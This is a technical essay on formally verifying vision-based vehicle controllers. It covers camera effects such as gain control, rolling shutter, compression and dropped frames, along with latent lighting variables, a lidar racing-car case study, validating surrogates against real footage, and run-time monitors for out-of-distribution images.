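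Automatic gain control brightens dark pictures and darkens bright ones. If a low sun doubles the average brightness, the camera may halve its gain, and a contrast of 200 levels between a car and the road shrinks to 100. The gain can be modelled as a latent variable with a fixed range, but a state variable is more precise because the gain usually depends on the brightness of earlier pictures.

Most cameras with a rolling shutter read their rows one after another. If a car turns at 20° per second and the readout takes 20 milliseconds, the camera turns by 0.4° between the first row and the last. With a focal length of 800 pixels, vertical edges then lean by almost 6 pixels. A camera surrogate that receives only positions can't reproduce this lean, because it depends on how fast the car is turning.

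Video compression rounds numbers that describe how quickly the brightness changes across a small block of the picture. JPEG, for example, uses blocks of 8×8 pixels and 64 of these numbers, one for each frequency. Rounding to multiples of q changes a number by at most q/2, so a star set can enclose the result with one generator per frequency. Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025), in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, verify networks against changes to frequencies instead of pixels, a natural starting point for compression. Video formats also predict each frame from earlier ones, so an error can persist over several frames.

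### Late and missing frames

In the closed-loop formula by Akinwande and colleagues, each command depends on an image of the current state. With a real camera, each image takes time to reach the network, and some frames never arrive.

If every image is one step old, the proof needs the previous distance as an extra state variable, and longer delays need more such variables. If frames can be dropped, each step has two possible cases, because the controller either computes a new command or repeats the last one. Ten steps therefore give 1,024 combinations. A tool can merge the cases, but the resulting set is larger.

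The proof also needs a limit on how many frames can go missing in a row, because a car that receives no frames will never start to brake. If a car moving at 20 m/s loses three frames just when it should brake fully, it stops about 2 m further on, according to the plant's equations. Verification tools can handle missing frames without analysing any new images, but the braking benchmark doesn't include them.

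### Sunlight that changes 20 times a second

In the braking proof with the sun as an input, Akinwande and colleagues let the sun's height take any value from 0° to 90° in every frame, although it stayed fixed in the drives they recorded for training. The latents of the older image generator also vary freely from one step to the next.

The proof stays sound, but it also has to cover impossible cases, such as the sun moving from the horizon to the zenith and back within a tenth of a second. Whether covering these cases matters depends on the controller.

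Suppose a car is p metres from the middle of its lane, and the lighting shifts the estimate of p by an error z between −1 and 1 metre. A controller that corrects too strongly moves the car to

p′ = p − 1.5 (p + z)

If the car starts in the middle and z stays constant, it never gets more than 1.5 m from the middle. If z can change at every step, an error of −1 first takes the car to 1.5 m, and an error of +1 then takes it to −2.25 m. With a limit of 2 m, the car is safe in any constant light, but a proof that lets z change at every step fails. With a correction factor of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the car stays within 1 m whether or not z changes.

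For the braking car, letting the sun's height vary during a run probably makes the proof only slightly too pessimistic if the same light always leads to the weakest braking, because the worst case is then a constant sun. But if the worst height depends on the distance, the proof combines the most harmful light for each distance into a single run that could never happen.

One remedy is to divide the sun's range into slices of, say, 10° and run a separate proof for each. The sun's height changes by at most 15° per hour, or 0.05° during a braking run, so the slices need only a small overlap. This multiplies the number of proofs by about nine, though each should be easier. Another remedy is to use the same latents for all the steps that are joined together. The three-step network by Cai and colleagues would then have 6 inputs instead of 14, but the next rounding would discard the latents' values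 unless the grid also recorded them.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids flicker by using no latents. In its tests, the ranges computed for the safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that has latents. But removing the latents also leaves real changes in light out of the proof.

Some changes are sudden. Noise differs in every frame, and a bridge can cast its shadow on the car within one step. But dirt on the lens stays in the same place for the whole run. A 5×5-pixel patch of dirt can be in 784 positions in a 32×32 frame. Verifying each position separately would keep the dirt fixed from frame to frame, but it would require 784 closed-loop proofs.

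### What a real racing car revealed

The main proofs with learned generators use simulated pictures of 8×16 or 32×32 pixels. If a 32-pixel-wide frame spans 90°, a car 1.8 m wide is only half a pixel wide at 60 m. Akinwande and colleagues recorded all their drives in one town of the simulator CARLA. They write that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and name training on real camera data as a next step.

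In *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (2020), Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues examined the gap between model and reality on a small physical racing car that steers by lidar. They trained a dozen networks to turn the raw distance measurements into steering commands, and found that the verification tools of the time could handle about 40 of the 1,081 laser rays in a typical scan.

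Verified networks also tended to drive safely in real surroundings that were similar to the model. But the real lidar produced faulty measurements in patterns that the model didn't include. For example, a shiny surface can reflect a laser beam away from the scanner, so a wall seems to be missing.

Lidar should be easy to model, because each ray measures the distance to the nearest surface, which can be calculated from a floor plan. A camera pixel also depends on colour, light and everything else in the table, so the gap between model and reality is probably larger for cameras. The study supports using verification where the model fits, but a proof can't reveal a fault that its model leaves out.

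### Comparing the surrogate with real footage

The most direct way to connect a proof to a real camera is to drive the vehicle, record its pictures along with its true state, and measure the surrogate's error. Comparing pixels is stricter than necessary. Geng, Li and colleagues argue that a surrogate has to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. They cover each part of the picture in turn and record how much the command changes, then train the surrogate to be most accurate in the parts that affect the command most.

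One could do the same with real footage by comparing the controller's command for the recorded picture with its command for the generated one. One could then add a bound on the difference to the proof as an extra range around the command. Conformal prediction can supply such a bound, with the limits described earlier.

The comparison depends on accurately recorded states. At 20 m, a half-metre error in the measured distance shifts the edge in the pinhole example by 2 pixels, so part of the measured difference would come from that error. Footage from the most important states is also scarce, because few people drive towards an obstacle so fast that they can barely stop. Test tracks with soft dummy cars can supply some of this footage.

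### Checking that the latents cover real conditions

A proof for all sun heights from 0° to 90° doesn't cover driving at night, so someone has to show that operating conditions lie within the proved ranges. The date and location are enough to check this for the sun. The ranges for the wildfire detector's blur come from manufacturing tolerances.

Latents without a physical meaning are harder to check. One can search for the latents that best reproduce each recorded picture and test whether they lie in the permitted range. If every one of about 3,000 independent drives passes, one can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of such drives would fail.

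Even complete coverage of every range leaves out effects that have no latent, such as a wet road that reflects the sun.

### Monitors that watch for unfamiliar pictures

A run-time monitor checks the pictures while the vehicle moves and hands control to a backup, such as an emergency brake, if something looks wrong. Isaac Ward and colleagues (2026), whom Akinwande and colleagues cite, used learned world models in this way to detect failures of a two-armed robot.

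For a camera-guided vehicle, the monitor could search for an image generated by the surrogate that differs from the camera image by at most δ per pixel. An encoder network could supply the state and latents to try. The encoder needn't be reliable, because the monitor compares the two images itself, so a poor choice of state and latents can only cause a false alarm.

As long as the monitor raises no alarm, every camera picture is within δ of one that the surrogate can produce. But the proof must then cover all pictures within δ, which again requires one input per pixel. Choosing δ is also difficult. If δ is far below the colour renderer's typical error of 30 grey levels, the monitor would reject ordinary frames, but a larger δ makes the proof harder.

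At 20 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame means one false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Waiting for three suspicious frames in a row would reduce false alarms, but it delays the response just when the car may need to brake. The backup also has to be able to prevent the accident. For a car at 20 m/s, an alarm 20 m from the obstacle comes too late even for full braking.

The monitor can also match an image to the wrong state. A small car 20 m away may look just like an ordinary car at 30 m. The surrogate can produce that image, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the distance estimate is 10 m too long. Detecting the error requires a second distance measurement, for example from radar, and the proof then depends on how reliable the radar is.
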